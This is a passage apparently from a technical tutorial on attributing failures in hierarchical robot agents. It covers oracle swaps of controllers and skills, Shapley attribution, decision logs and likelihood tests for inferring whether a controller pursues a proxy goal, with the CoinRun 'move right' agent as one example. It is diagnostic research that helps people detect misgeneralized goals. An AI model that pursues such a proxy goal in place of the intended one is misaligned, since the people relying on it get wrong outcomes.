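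Sometimes the oracle is too weak. In *π0.5* (2025), a human expert chose the subtasks to provide an upper bound on performance, but the model's own choices did better. This may be because a learned controller produces commands like those in the skills' training data, while a person may not. When Lee and colleagues removed the keyframes and relied on instructions alone, their low-level policy often failed if a correct instruction used unfamiliar wording. A human oracle who phrases things unusually would lower *S*_oracle, and the loss would be counted as skill failure.

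Recorded subgoals have a different weakness, which is that they can become outdated during an episode. In *From Grasps to Dexterity* (2026), the oracle gives a simulated robot the subgoals from a demonstration in order, moving to the next when the hand gets close enough to the current one. With 100 training demonstrations, this succeeded in 57.8% of episodes on average across six tasks. The learned controller came close to the oracle in most settings and beat it in several. If the robot knocks an object out of place, the oracle continues with subgoals for the object's old position, while the learned controller can respond to the change. The oracle therefore causes some of the failures in the remaining 42.2% of episodes, so they can't all be attributed to the skills.

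If the oracle does no better than the agent's controller, the controller may be sound or the oracle may be poor. For Robot B, a few isolated tests of the walking skill would show which explanation is right.

Differences in timing can also distort the comparison. An oracle consulted every second can correct mistakes sooner than a controller consulted every eight seconds. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) varied how long the low-level policy ran before control returned to the upper level. Shorter intervals generally improved performance, and very long ones caused multi-step tasks to run out of time. Timing could account for some of the oracle's advantage in Caselli and colleagues' experiment, since a single recording supplies a consistent series of subgoals, while a controller that keeps replanning may change course. The simplest precaution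 is to consult the oracle when the agent would have consulted its own controller.

### Replacing only part of the controller

A full swap replaces all three of the controller's functions: perceiving the scene, judging whether the last skill has finished, and choosing the next one. A partial oracle replaces one and leaves the others to the learned controller. If correct perception is enough to restore performance, the controller was choosing sensibly for the scene as it had perceived it, and a proxy goal isn't needed to explain the failure.

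Hu and colleagues did this with a simulated two-armed robot. A vision-language model gave commands such as "pick up the banana" to a low-level policy. The researchers used three groups of five tasks, with 200 trials per task: short tasks, long tasks that combine several skills, and reasoning tasks with indirect instructions such as "put the sourest fruit in the bowl".

The controller's perception came from the simulator's record of which objects were touching, so it had certain information about whether the gripper was holding the banana. The controller still had to choose how to respond.

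| What the controller received | Short | Long | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | 67.6% | 38.8% | 69.2% |
| Image and a model-written description | 67.9% | 35.7% | 62.8% |
| The same, with estimated object positions | 73.9% | 47.9% | 68.5% |
| The same, with true contacts instead of positions | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |

The second and fourth rows are the fairest to compare because the controller receives a written description in both. Giving it the true contacts raised success on long tasks by 16.7 points, so a substantial part of the loss came from not knowing the state of the scene. Replacing the whole controller would have attributed the same loss to it without showing that better perception could recover that loss.

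The researchers took the termination signal from a model that used the simulator's state to judge whether each command had succeeded. Compared with returning control every eight seconds, this raised success from 52.4% to 57.4% on long tasks and from 72.6% to 80.9% on reasoning tasks. It made little difference on short tasks, which seldom need a second command.

This detector was not a perfect oracle, since a model still had to interpret the information. The researchers deliberately corrupted its outputs to test how much its mistakes mattered. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false reports of success did much more damage than missed successes, probably because the controller moved on with the previous step unfinished. Missed successes might do more harm on a real robot than in this test, because a real detector could make the same mistake many times in a row. Here, each error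 was independent, so the next check would usually correct it.

Partial oracles are easier to interpret when they improve performance than when they don't. Hu and colleagues also gave the controller records of its last one, three or five steps, or of the whole episode, and performance hardly changed. The controller may already have had all the information it needed, or it may have been unable to use the extra information. The result would be just as ambiguous if Robot A received each dock number as text and still named the nearest dock.

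### Random, constant and absent controllers

An oracle shows how well the skills can do under good direction. A deliberately uninformative controller gives a lower reference point. The simplest one picks at random, and one that always picks dock 2 would do equally well if the labels are evenly spread. Robot A's 10.6% is below the 17.7% that either would achieve, which suggests a systematic preference for wrong docks that the oracle comparison alone could not reveal.

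The lower reference point also tests whether the controller affects the outcome at all. This test works best in conditions where the agent normally succeeds, because a score that is already low has little room to fall. Suppose the printed dock is again the nearest, as in training, so that Robots A and B both deliver 88.5% of parcels correctly. Suppose also that when someone names a farther dock, Robot B's walking skill still goes to the nearest one 85.4% of the time. Replacing the controllers with random ones would then have very different effects:

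| Printed dock is the nearest | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Own controller | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Random controller | 17.7% | 80.1% |

Robot B hardly needs its controller, because the walking skill now determines which dock it goes to. Had the random controller made no difference at all, the original controller would not have been determining the robot's behaviour under those conditions, so its goal could not explain that behaviour. The experimenter should record where the parcels go as well as how many arrive correctly, because when a task has several acceptable outcomes, the controller could determine which one occurs without affecting the success rate.

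A related check is to remove the controller. Hu and colleagues gave the user's instruction directly to the low-level policy and compared this with a basic two-level system. On short tasks, both succeeded 69.6% of the time. On long tasks, adding the basic controller raised the success rate from 25.3% to 40.6%. A single agent can therefore depend on its controller for some tasks and not for others.

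*π0.5* includes a similar comparison. The full model did best, followed by a version that did not explicitly choose subtasks while running, though it had been trained on examples of such choices. A version trained without those examples did significantly worse. The lower level had apparently learned much of what the controller would otherwise have to supply. In a system like this, a correct sequence of actions is weak evidence that the controller chose correctly.

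Training can also make a skill less responsive to its controller. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of π0.5 on a single instruction and used it as the lower level of a two-level system. The fine-tuned copy responded less to other instructions, and the system's success on three tasks fell from 73.3% to 32.0%. The controller's model had not changed, but someone who saw only the final score might suspect the controller.

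A Stanford course project suggests the same problem in a simulated grasping task. A controller proposed subgoals to a lower-level policy that had to pick up a cube and move it to a target. When that policy learned partly from the task's own reward, the robot's success rate reached 100%. When the students gradually removed this reward during training, so the policy had to rely on the subgoals, the success rate stayed near zero. They concluded that the controller contributed little.

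Their comparison is suggestive, but it changes how the policy learns and does not test what a trained policy responds to. Poor subgoals could have prevented the second policy from learning even if the first one follows its controller. A more direct test would be to freeze the successful robot's weights and send it random subgoals. If it still brought the cube to the target, its behavior was not directed by the controller's subgoals.

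## Replacing each level in turn and comparing the results

Swapping in an oracle controller measures what an agent would gain from perfect choices, but it leaves the skills as they were. An experimenter can also do the opposite and keep the learned controller while oracle skills carry out whatever it calls. Together with the original agent and a version in which both levels are oracles, this gives a two-by-two design with four combinations. The EDITH and Hi-LeWM experiments replaced only the controller, so they covered two of the four. For Robots A and B after the shift, the share of correct deliveries would be:

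| After the shift | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller, learned skills | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| Oracle controller, learned skills | 0.885 | 0.106 |
| Learned controller, oracle skills | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| Oracle controller, oracle skills | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Oracle skills fix Robot B completely. They barely help Robot A, but they make its mistakes easier to interpret because every parcel now arrives at the dock the controller chose. If 88% of parcels go to the nearest dock, that is evidence of a proxy goal. The run with an oracle controller could not provide this evidence because it replaced the agent's own controller.

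In a simulator, an oracle skill can be a program that moves the parcel straight to where a successful skill would have left it, or a motion planner that knows every object's exact position. On a physical robot, it can be a person steering by remote control. The oracle has to obey the controller's call even when the call is a mistake. If the controller calls "walk to dock 2" for a parcel labelled dock 4, and the operator steers the robot to dock 4 instead, Robot A would score 1.0 and look the same as Robot B.

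Running both oracles together is also useful, because a score below 1.0 means something other than the two levels causes part of the loss, such as a time limit that is too short or a command format that can't express the right choice.

### Why the order of replacement matters

Robot A falls 0.894 short of a perfect score. If the experimenter replaces the controller with an oracle first, success rises by 0.779, and oracle skills then add the remaining 0.115. If the experimenter replaces the skills first, success rises by only 0.014, and the oracle controller then adds 0.880. The loss attributed to the skills is therefore about eight times larger when the controller is replaced first.

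The difference comes from parcels on which both levels fail. If skill failures are independent of the choice of dock, 77.9% of Robot A's parcels go wrong only because of the controller, 1.4% only because of a skill, and 10.1% because of both. Replacing only one level fixes none of the parcels with two faults, so they all count toward the gain from whichever level the experimenter replaces second.

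Write *v*(∅) for the success rate with both learned levels, *v*(C) for the rate with only an oracle controller, *v*(S) for the rate with only oracle skills, and *v*(CS) for the rate with both oracles. The interaction is

*I* = *v*(CS) − *v*(C) − *v*(S) + *v*(∅).

For Robot A, this is 1 − 0.885 − 0.12 + 0.106 = 0.101, the share of parcels with two faults. For Robot B it is zero, so the order makes no difference.

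When the interaction is large and positive, an engineer who tries one repair at a time can miss both faults. Robot E has a controller like Robot A's and a put-down skill that usually fails when the robot approaches a dock from the side. Its success rate is 0.013 with both learned levels, 0.106 with an oracle controller, 0.12 with oracle skills and 1.0 with both oracles, which gives an interaction of 0.787. Either repair alone raises the success rate by about ten percentage points, so each could look hardly worth making.

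The interaction can also be negative. For example, a robot's controller might always pick a wet aisle, and its walking skill might always slip on wet floors. Either a better choice of aisle or a steadier walk would raise the success rate from 0 to 1, so the interaction is −1. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes the same problem for individual steps taken by language-model agents. If a failure requires two bad steps, each looks fully responsible when tested while the other stays bad, and their effects add up to about 2, but each looks irrelevant when tested after the other has been replaced.

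The Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory, deals with this by averaging over every order of replacement. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, applied it to language-model agents with separate modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. For a set *N* of *n* modules, the value of module *i* is

φ_*i* = Σ_*T* [|*T*|! (*n* − |*T*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*T* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*T*)],

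where *T* runs over every subset of *N* that leaves out *i*. With only two levels, both weights are one half:

- controller: φ_C = ½[*v*(C) − *v*(∅)] + ½[*v*(CS) − *v*(S)]
- skills: φ_S = ½[*v*(S) − *v*(∅)] + ½[*v*(CS) − *v*(C)]

A level's value is the gain from replacing it alone, plus half of the interaction. For Robot A, the controller's value is ½(0.779 + 0.880), or about 0.83, and the skills' value is ½(0.014 + 0.115), or about 0.064. The two values add up to the whole shortfall of 0.894.

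Every extra part doubles the number of combinations to run. Yang and colleagues needed 16 for their four modules. *AEL* (2026) uses eight for an agent's tools, planner and memory. It also calculates a score that needs less computation, by comparing the actual outcome with the outcome after replacing one module with its default. For long sequences of steps, *Causal Agent Replay* estimates the Shapley value from a random sample of orders.

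### What the average does not mean

The formula attributes 0.83 of Robot A's 0.894 shortfall, or 93%, to the controller. The controller named the wrong dock in 98% of the failed deliveries and was the only level at fault in 87% of them. The 93% lies halfway between these figures because the formula averages the two orders of replacement, which splits the failures with two faults equally between the levels. Nothing that happened in the warehouse justifies an equal split, so the 93% is not the percentage of failures that the controller caused.

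The average doesn't predict what a repair would achieve either. Replacing Robot A's controller alone gains 0.779, somewhat less than the 0.83 attributed to it. Making its skills perfect gains 0.014, less than a quarter of the 0.064 attributed to them. An engineer deciding what to fix should look at the four success rates themselves. For each agent in a team, *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) estimates a Shapley value and separately simulates whether the task would succeed if that agent performed normally, then combines the two into one score.

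The result also depends on the mixture of test episodes. If the printed dock is the nearest one for half of the parcels, Robot A delivers 49.6% of all parcels correctly, and the loss attributed to its controller falls from 0.83 to 0.41, even though the controller hasn't changed. An investigator should therefore calculate the values separately for distinguishing episodes.

The choice of replacement matters just as much. Yang and colleagues used a small language model, Llama3-8b-instruct, for their default modules and replaced them with modules that ran on the model under test. Their values therefore measure improvement over the small model. A two-by-two experiment with oracles measures how far a module falls short of perfect performance, so the same module could score well on one scale and poorly on the other.

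The investigator can't identify a goal from these numbers, or from the oracle controller's result alone, because a controller that misread most labels could produce the same results. The investigator would still have to look at where the misdirected parcels went.

### When a better part makes the whole worse

Engineers studied part-by-part replacement before language models controlled robots. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) examined a system that captioned photographs in three stages. A visual detector listed words for what was in the photograph. A language model turned those words into 500 likely captions without seeing the photograph, and a reranker chose the caption that matched it best.

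The researchers paid online workers to correct the output of each stage, fed the corrections back into the system, and had workers rate the final captions. They did this for 1,000 images.

| Stage that people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Improving the reranker helped more than improving the detector, contrary to what the system's designers had expected. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, and making all three changes together gained 29.1, so the interactions largely cancelled out or were small on average.

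Some individual corrections made captions worse. When the workers corrected only the detector's list of activities, satisfactory captions fell by 0.7 points to 57.1%. That drop could be chance, but one of the paper's examples shows how a correction can do harm. The detector had wrongly listed "computer" for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. With an accurate list, the language model gave a teddy bear in glasses such a low probability that it produced a caption about a person, which was worse than the original. Nushi and colleagues call this non-monotonic error and point out that it can also happen when engineers have tuned a later stage to suppress an earlier stage's mistakes.

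Better skills can lower a robot's score in a similar way. *PartInstruct* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2025) gave a simulated robot arm tasks that involve particular parts of an object, such as lifting a bottle while turning its cap to face the front. The controller was a vision-language model that chose among five types of skill, including grasping, touching and rotating. The study paired three such models first with a learned low-level policy, then with an oracle motion planner that carried out the same kinds of instruction.

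| Controller | Learned low-level policy | Oracle motion planner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0 Flash | 31.7% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4o | 25.1% | 17.9% |
| Gemini-1.5 Flash | 22.4% | 17.7% |

All three did worse overall with the oracle. The learned policy's results have standard errors of 3 to 5 points, so the smallest drop could be chance, but chance is less likely to explain all three.

The swap also changed the timing. With the learned policy, the controller issued a new instruction after a fixed number of steps, based on each skill's average length in training (for example, 130 for a grasp and 22 for a rotation). With the motion planner, the controller had to wait until the arm had finished. Yin and colleagues think this is the likely reason for the drop. The motion planner carried out a wrong instruction to the end, and the controller then struggled to recover. With the learned policy, the controller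 could replace a wrong instruction before the arm had done much harm. Interrupting the motion planner after the same number of steps would show how much of the drop came from timing.

A misdirected controller would produce a drop like this if its wrong instructions did lasting damage when skills carried them out fully. Ordinary planning errors would too, and they fit Yin and colleagues' explanation better. Suppose a controller gives the right instruction 60% of the time when first asked and 80% of the time when asked again partway through. An oracle skill that always finishes the first instruction succeeds in 60% of episodes. A slower skill that gets a second instruction in half of the episodes, before anything irreversible has happened, succeeds in 70%. The slower skill helps only because the second instruction is more likely to be right. A controller with a fixed proxy goal would usually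 repeat its wrong instruction, so asking it again would help little.

Yin and colleagues also gave the learned low-level policy the true sequence of instructions. It succeeded in 21.0% of episodes, compared with 31.7% when Gemini-2.0 Flash gave the instructions. So for the best pair, replacing either level alone lowered the score. The true instructions may have done worse because a fixed sequence doesn't repeat an instruction when the arm fumbles. If we assume that true instructions and the motion planner together would always succeed, the Shapley average assigns 0.33 to the controller and 0.35 to the skills. Someone who saw only those two numbers would wrongly expect replacing either level alone to help.

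### True subgoals and perfect execution

Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026) replaced each level in separate tests in *RoboMME*. They built 16 simulated tasks that require memory, such as swinging a cube back and forth a set number of times, or finding a cube hidden under one of several containers after the containers have changed places.

In one test, the simulator supplied true subgoals to low-level policies fine-tuned from π0.5. Success averaged 84.1% when each subgoal included the target's position in the camera image, and 49.6% when it was only a plain sentence such as "pick up the green cube". The subgoals were correct in both cases, so the 34.5-point difference depends on the interface and on how well each policy had learned to use it. An investigator who tried only plain sentences would attribute the extra failures to the skills.

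Success fell sharply when models wrote the subgoals. With positions included, the success rate was 32.7% for a small vision-language model fine-tuned for the job and 11.6% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, which was only prompted.

In the other test, people and models made the choices for an executor that always succeeded. They watched short video clips of the episode, picked the next action from a list and indicated its target in the image. Eighteen people completed 800 episodes between them.

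| Who chose the actions | Success |
|---|---|
| People | 90.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 27.9% |

The human participants knew the goal and had perfect skills, yet they failed in nearly one episode in ten. Dai and colleagues report that participants forgot parts of a path they had seen or lost count of the actions they had chosen. The models' much lower scores aren't evidence of a proxy goal either. Dai and colleagues suggest that the simulated scenes differ too much from the models' training data, and that the models struggle to turn what they see into a sequence of decisions.

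Looking at single tasks shows more clearly which level is the obstacle:

| Task | True subgoals with positions, learned policy | People, perfect executor | Gemini-2.5-Pro, perfect executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg as shown in a video | 15.6% | 98% | 32% |
| Find a cube after containers swap places | 99.2% | 92% | 18% |
| Retrace a pattern shown in a video | 97.0% | 84% | 4% |

The learned policy usually can't insert the peg even with correct subgoals, so a better controller alone would not solve that task. In the other two tasks, the policy almost always succeeds with correct subgoals, and choosing the actions is the hard part.

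These tests don't form a clean two-by-two comparison because Gemini-2.5-Pro had different information in each. When it wrote subgoals for the learned policy, it received the current image, a list of its earlier subgoals and, in some tasks, an introductory video. With the perfect executor, it saw clips of the episode as it unfolded and chose from a list of actions. If we assume that perfect choices with the perfect executor would always succeed, the four success rates are 11.6%, 84.1%, 47.9% and 100%, and the interaction is −20.4 points. A negative interaction would normally suggest that the two replacements repair some of the same failures. Here, it may only mean that Gemini chose better when it had more video and a fixed list of options.

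### Levels that have adapted to each other

A swap can also lower the score because the two levels have learned to work with each other. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated robots whose controller plans a task as a series of images. The low-level policy moves the arm to make the scene match each image in turn.

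In ORCHID, a method by Grislain and colleagues, both levels first learn from demonstrations. The robot then practises, and the researchers retrain both levels on its successful attempts, repeating this cycle several times. The controller learns to plan scenes that this particular low-level policy can reach, and the policy learns to carry out the kind of plan that this controller makes. The researchers call this co-adaptation.

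To see what each level contributed, they ran one cycle and then tested every combination of original and retrained levels. The original and retrained versions had learned from the same amount of data. The scores are the average number of tasks, out of five, that the robot completed in a row on CALVIN, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks.

| | Original low-level policy | Retrained low-level policy |
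|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 2.69 | 2.86 |
| Retrained controller | 2.45 | 2.89 |

Retraining only the controller made the robot perform worse, although the scenes the controller planned were closer to what the low-level policy then achieved. Grislain and colleagues attribute this to images leaving out part of the situation, so that the arm can reach the same planned scene in ways that lead to success or failure. The original low-level policy had learned how to approach and grasp objects using plans based on human demonstrations, and the retrained controller's plans differed from those.

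Retraining the controller raised performance by 0.03 tasks with the retrained low-level policy but lowered it by 0.24 with the original one. The Shapley average of these two effects is about −0.1 tasks. An engineer who discarded the retrained controller because of this negative average would rule out the best pair, in which both levels are retrained.

Oracle subgoals cause the same difficulty. When Grislain and colleagues supplied true subgoals from demonstrations, the original low-level policy succeeded at 90.0% of single tasks and the retrained one at 87.6%. After three cycles, the low-level policy did slightly better with its own controller's plans (92.1%) than with the true subgoals (91.2%), so the usual accounting would assign the controller a loss of −0.9 points. The true subgoals lead to the intended outcome, but they reflect how a person moved the arm, which may not suit a policy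 that has adapted to a different controller.

In an extreme case, two levels that learned together might use "dock 2" to mean dock 4. If a human oracle replaced the controller and sent "dock 4", the skills would deliver to the wrong dock. This would look like a skill failure, even though the original pair had worked perfectly. So when an oracle controller doesn't improve the results, the agent's own controller may still be at fault, because a mismatch between the oracle and the skills can cancel the gain from better choices.

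The experimenter can estimate how much a poor match between controller and skills lowers success by running the same four combinations before the shift, when the learned pair still works. Before the relabelling, Robot A delivers 88.5% of parcels correctly with either controller. Afterwards, the oracle controller raises success by 77.9 points, and a poor match can't explain that gain. With another robot, the oracle might lower success by 5 points before the shift and raise it by 30 points after. If the mismatch lowers success by about the same amount in both conditions, the oracle's better choices add about 35 points. But the shift may change the effect of the mismatch, for example if the oracle now sends commands that the skills rarely received in training. Testing the skills on those commands in isolation would show whether it has.

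## Reading the record of which skills were chosen

An oracle swap can show that Robot A's controller is at fault, but not what the controller was pursuing. To find that out, the operator needs a selection log, which records the controller's input at each decision, the skills available, the skill it chose, and how that skill ended. At four skill calls per parcel, 100 parcels produce 400 entries, few enough for one person to read.

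### What to record

Each entry should contain:

- The observation, meaning the exact input that the controller received. Without it, nobody can tell a misread label from an ignored one.
- The available skills. Naming the nearest dock is no evidence of a proxy goal if the other docks were closed. This list also lets the operator count requests for targets that don't exist.
- The probability that the controller gave each skill. With two docks open, a controller that always takes its most probable option will name the nearest dock every time, whether it gives that dock a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.
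- Any value estimates. If the controller rates the walk to the printed dock as likely to fail, it may be avoiding a skill that it considers unreliable.
- The termination, meaning when the skill stopped and why.
- The outcome, meaning what the skill had achieved by then, compared with what the call asked for.

A log of chosen skills can easily omit the reason each skill ended. *LADDER* (2026) is a benchmark of simulated pick-and-place tasks that require between one and ten placements. One of the systems it tests moves on to the next placement when the gripper opens after a grasp, or when 300 steps have passed without a release. In one group of tasks, the timer caused 68% of these transitions. Without the reasons, a reader of the log would take these timeouts as signs that the robot had finished an attempt.

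The log should record the outcome at the time, because it may be hard to work out later. *LADDER* tried to reconstruct the simulator's results for 504 placements from the logged positions and sizes of the objects, and matched only 73% of them.

A system with no decision log can't be diagnosed in this way, however good it is. The most successful system in *LADDER*, GPT-Policy, completed 62.0% of tasks, but it kept no record of its decisions. The researchers could classify its failures only by what happened to the object, such as a missed grasp, and couldn't count the controller's mistakes. (In a simulator, it is also worth saving the full state with each entry, so that the experimenter can rerun the episode from that decision.)

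### Scoring a choice when it is made

The operator should judge each choice by the situation in which the controller made it. Robot B's controller names the right dock for all 100 of its parcels, but only about 11 arrive, so scoring its choices by the outcome of the episode would count about 89 correct choices as mistakes. Scoring by outcome would also count a wrong choice as correct if a faulty walking skill happened to take the robot to the right dock.

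The controller's choice can be judged against the true state of the warehouse or against what the controller could see. If a smudged 8 looks like a 3, naming dock 3 is wrong by the first standard but reasonable by the second. Both scores are worth keeping, since a choice that is wrong only by the first standard is not evidence of a proxy goal.

*LADDER* scores controllers' decisions against the simulator's true state. Its controllers, which it calls orchestrators, break an instruction into subgoals such as "put the carrot on the plate", send them one at a time to a low-level policy, and decide when to move on. Each time an orchestrator moved on, the researchers checked whether the simulator counted the old subgoal as complete. If it was incomplete and the orchestrator never came back to it, they attributed the failure to the orchestrator. If the carrot was on the plate when the orchestrator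 moved on and the arm knocked it off later, the decision was right and the failure was physical.

In the Franka arm tasks, one system failed 4.8% of its subgoals because the arm put the object in the wrong place, even though the orchestrator had given a correct command. An observer who saw only where the objects ended up could have wrongly blamed the orchestrator, as with Robot B.

Two of the systems used the same gripper signal to detect the end of an attempt. The first then moved on without checking, while the second passed a camera image to a vision-language model and retried the subgoal if the model classified it as incomplete. The table gives the share of all subgoals that failed from each cause, averaged over the benchmark's three groups of tasks.

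| Why the subgoal was lost | No check | Visual check |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator moved on too early | 32.6% | 3.4% |
| Other orchestrator mistakes | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Robot never got to it | 5.7% | 21.8% |
| Physical and other causes | 16.7% | 24.1% |
| **All lost subgoals** | **55.5%** | **53.1%** |

The check removed most of the orchestrator's mistakes, but the share of lost subgoals fell by only 2.4 points. The robot now kept retrying an unfinished subgoal, often until time ran out, instead of abandoning it. Task success rose from 21.7% to 25.0%. Even with the true subgoals and perfect checks from the simulator, the same low-level policies completed only 29.6% of tasks, so physical skill had become the main limit.

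A system can also make more controller mistakes and still do better. PSP-Agent, which plans with the same vision-language model but moves the arm with programmed tools, wrongly treated 16.2% of its subgoals as complete but finished 40.1% of tasks, partly because its tools had exact depth measurements from the simulator. So the number of bad decisions in a log doesn't show how much a better controller would help.

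The orchestrator without a check for subgoal completion moved on too early because it had no information that the subgoal was unfinished, so this error is also not evidence of a proxy goal.

### Which goal fits the choices best

After scoring the choices, the operator can compare explanations for the wrong ones. Suppose they leave only two docks open for each of 100 test parcels: the nearest dock and the one printed on the parcel's label. Robot A's controller selects the nearest dock 88 times and the printed dock 12 times.

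As in the earlier calculation with 25 parcels, each candidate goal predicts one choice per parcel. This time, allow a fixed slip rate of 5%, so that a controller with that goal makes the predicted choice with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. If the goal predicts *a* of the choices correctly and *b* incorrectly, the log-likelihood is

ln *L* = *a* ln 0.95 + *b* ln 0.05.

| Hypothesis | Calculation | Log-likelihood |
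|---|---|---|
| Nearest dock | 88 ln 0.95 + 12 ln 0.05 | −40.5 |
| Printed dock | 12 ln 0.95 + 88 ln 0.05 | −264.2 |
| Random choice | 100 ln 0.5 | −69.3 |

The unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. "Nearest dock" scores about 224 nats higher than "printed dock" and about 29 higher than random choice. A lead of 29 nats means that the log is around three trillion times more probable if the controller was heading for the nearest dock than if it was choosing at random.

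Leaving out the random hypothesis can lead to a badly wrong conclusion. Suppose another controller names the nearest dock 55 times and the printed dock 45 times, about what we would expect from tossing a coin. "Nearest dock" still fits better than "printed dock" by 29 nats, even though both goals fit very poorly. But random choice fits better than "nearest dock" by 68 nats. At this slip rate, a controller has to name the nearest dock at least 79 times in 100 before that goal fits better than random choice.

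The number of available docks also matters. If all five had been open and the controller's choices had still split 88 to 12, "nearest dock" would have beaten random choice by 104 nats instead of 29, because a random controller would have chosen the nearest dock only a fifth of the time.

The slip rate should be fixed in advance, or at least kept below one half. With two docks, a controller that aims for the printed dock and slips 88% of the time makes exactly the same choices as one that aims for the nearest dock and slips 12% of the time, so the two goals fit equally well if the rate can take any value.

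The calculation also treats the 100 choices as independent. If the operator tested ten different parcels ten times each, and the controller always made the same choice for the same input, there were only ten independent choices. The lead over random choice would then be about 2.9 nats, a factor of 18.

### Proxies found by reading the log

The goal that fits best may still fit imperfectly. A controller with a 5% slip rate would make 12 or more slips in 100 choices only about 0.4% of the time, so slips at that rate may not explain Robot A's 12 printed choices. The slip rate may be higher, and raising it to 12% improves the fit by 3.8 nats. Or the operator may notice that ten of the 12 parcels were heavy and suspect a more detailed rule, such as "nearest dock, unless the parcel is heavy".

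That rule fits the log partly because the operator devised it to do so. Parcels have many features, and some will match the choices by chance. Suppose a controller makes 20 random choices between two docks, and the operator considers 1,000 unrelated rules. On average, about one of them will match at least 17 of the 20 choices. A rule that matches 17 beats random choice by 4 nats, or about 55 to 1, which would look convincing to an operator who ignored the other 999 rules.

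The operator could in principle correct for the search by subtracting ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, but someone who spots a pattern while reading a log doesn't know how many other patterns they would have noticed. It is simpler to write the rule down and test it on fresh episodes, where a rule that fit the log by luck will match only about half of the choices. For Robot A, those episodes should include heavy and light parcels with the same labels and distances.

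Langosco and colleagues admitted that goals other than the ones they had guessed might explain the same behaviour. For CoinRun, one alternative to "move right" was "go to the tall wall that faces left". They treated this ambiguity as a reason to run another experiment.

### Questioning the controller offline

With the observations saved, the operator can edit one, send it back to the controller and see what it chooses, without moving the robot. For Robot A, they could change only the dock number on the label, or only the distances on the map. If the controller's choices change when the distances change but not when the label does, that is direct evidence that nearness affects them. The original log shows only that the controller usually chose the nearest dock, which could also have been the best lit.

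The edited input has to resemble one the controller might receive, because a crudely pasted label could affect the controller's choice for reasons unrelated to its goal. Offline questions also cover only one decision at a time, so they can't show how the controller would respond to what the skill did next.

*LADDER* tested the controllers' vision-language models on saved scenes. On 145 scenes, the models had to break an instruction into subgoals. On 562 frames from recorded episodes, they had to judge whether a subgoal was finished, track the state of every subgoal and choose the next one. The best models planned correctly for 93.1% of scenes, but none tracked every subgoal correctly in more than 70.8% of frames. So these models usually understood the instruction but often lost track of what the robot had done.

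Gemini 3.7 Flash, which most of the systems used, recognised 59.4% of finished subgoals in this offline test. It recognised 61.8% when it served as the visual check in real episodes, over 23,145 calls. The close match suggests that offline answers can predict how a controller will behave in operation, even though most of the test frames came from other systems' episodes.

Changing the label is a better test than removing it, because a strong default preference doesn't prove that a controller ignores its instructions. If an operator blanks out the label, the dock Robot A chooses shows only what it prefers when nothing tells it where to go. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *APT* on policies that control a robot from images and instructions. With four cans on the table, they gave the instruction "Move any can to the bowl". One policy picked the red can 61% of the time and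 the black one 36%. But when the instruction named a particular can, the policy's choices shifted towards that can.

### When values and choices disagree

Reinforcement-learning agents often have an actor, which chooses what to do, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Inferring an agent's goal from the critic's estimates can mislead because the actor may have learned a different proxy, as happened in the CoinRun agent.

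Langosco and colleagues used 950 images to show that the critic valued the end of the level whether or not the coin was there. They also calculated how much each part of an image influenced the critic's estimate, and the end wall had at least as much influence as the coin. Someone with only these results would conclude that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. An actor whose goal was "go to the wall" would have stopped there or come back, so this result supports "move right" as the better description.

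A hierarchical agent's log should therefore record value estimates separately from choices. Both are useful, but the likelihood comparison should use the choices, because they determine which skill runs.

### Who keeps making the mistake

Logs often contain loops in which the controller gives a command, the skill fails and the controller tries again. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, propose a rule for assigning blame in teams of language-model agents where a planner gives instructions and an executor carries them out. They blame the planner if it repeats essentially the same command despite repeated errors, and the executor if the planner makes sensible changes to its commands and the results are still wrong.

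In one example, a web-browsing agent (the executor) finds that version 1 is out of date and returns a link to version 2. The planner keeps telling it to explore version 1, so the planner is responsible for the failure. In another, the planner asks for a 24-hour shop with self-service printing. The executor ignores the self-service requirement, and ignores it again after the planner points out the omission, so the executor is responsible.

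The rule is part of a larger method that uses a language model to analyse failure logs. Given both the log and the correct answer to the task, the full method identified the responsible agent in 77.6% of 58 logs from one hand-built system, but it identified the exact step in only 29.3%. When the stage containing the rule and three other checks was removed, accuracy on the responsible agent fell to 51.7%. Wang and colleagues didn't test the rule separately, and none of their agents was a robot.

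Applied to robots, the rule would sometimes attribute a failure to the wrong level. Chen and colleagues' controller repeated "Grasp the screw" after the arm had picked up a toy corn cob. The rule would attribute this failure to the controller, but the low-level policy had never learned the word "screw". The controller could have helped by pointing to the screw instead of naming it, so the rule does identify something that might have ended the repetition, but not where the fault began.

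Repeating a command can also be sensible, because a skill that works 97% of the time will occasionally fail, and calling it again is usually the best response. Three failures in a row would happen by chance only about once in 37,000 sets of three calls, so by then the controller should try something else. The number of failures that justifies switching has to depend on how reliable the skill is in isolated tests.

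The rule would also miss Robot A. When its controller selects the nearest dock, the robot usually walks there and puts the parcel down without error. A controller with a proxy goal may never enter a loop, because its skills keep achieving the subgoals it sets.

### Sorting failures without a log

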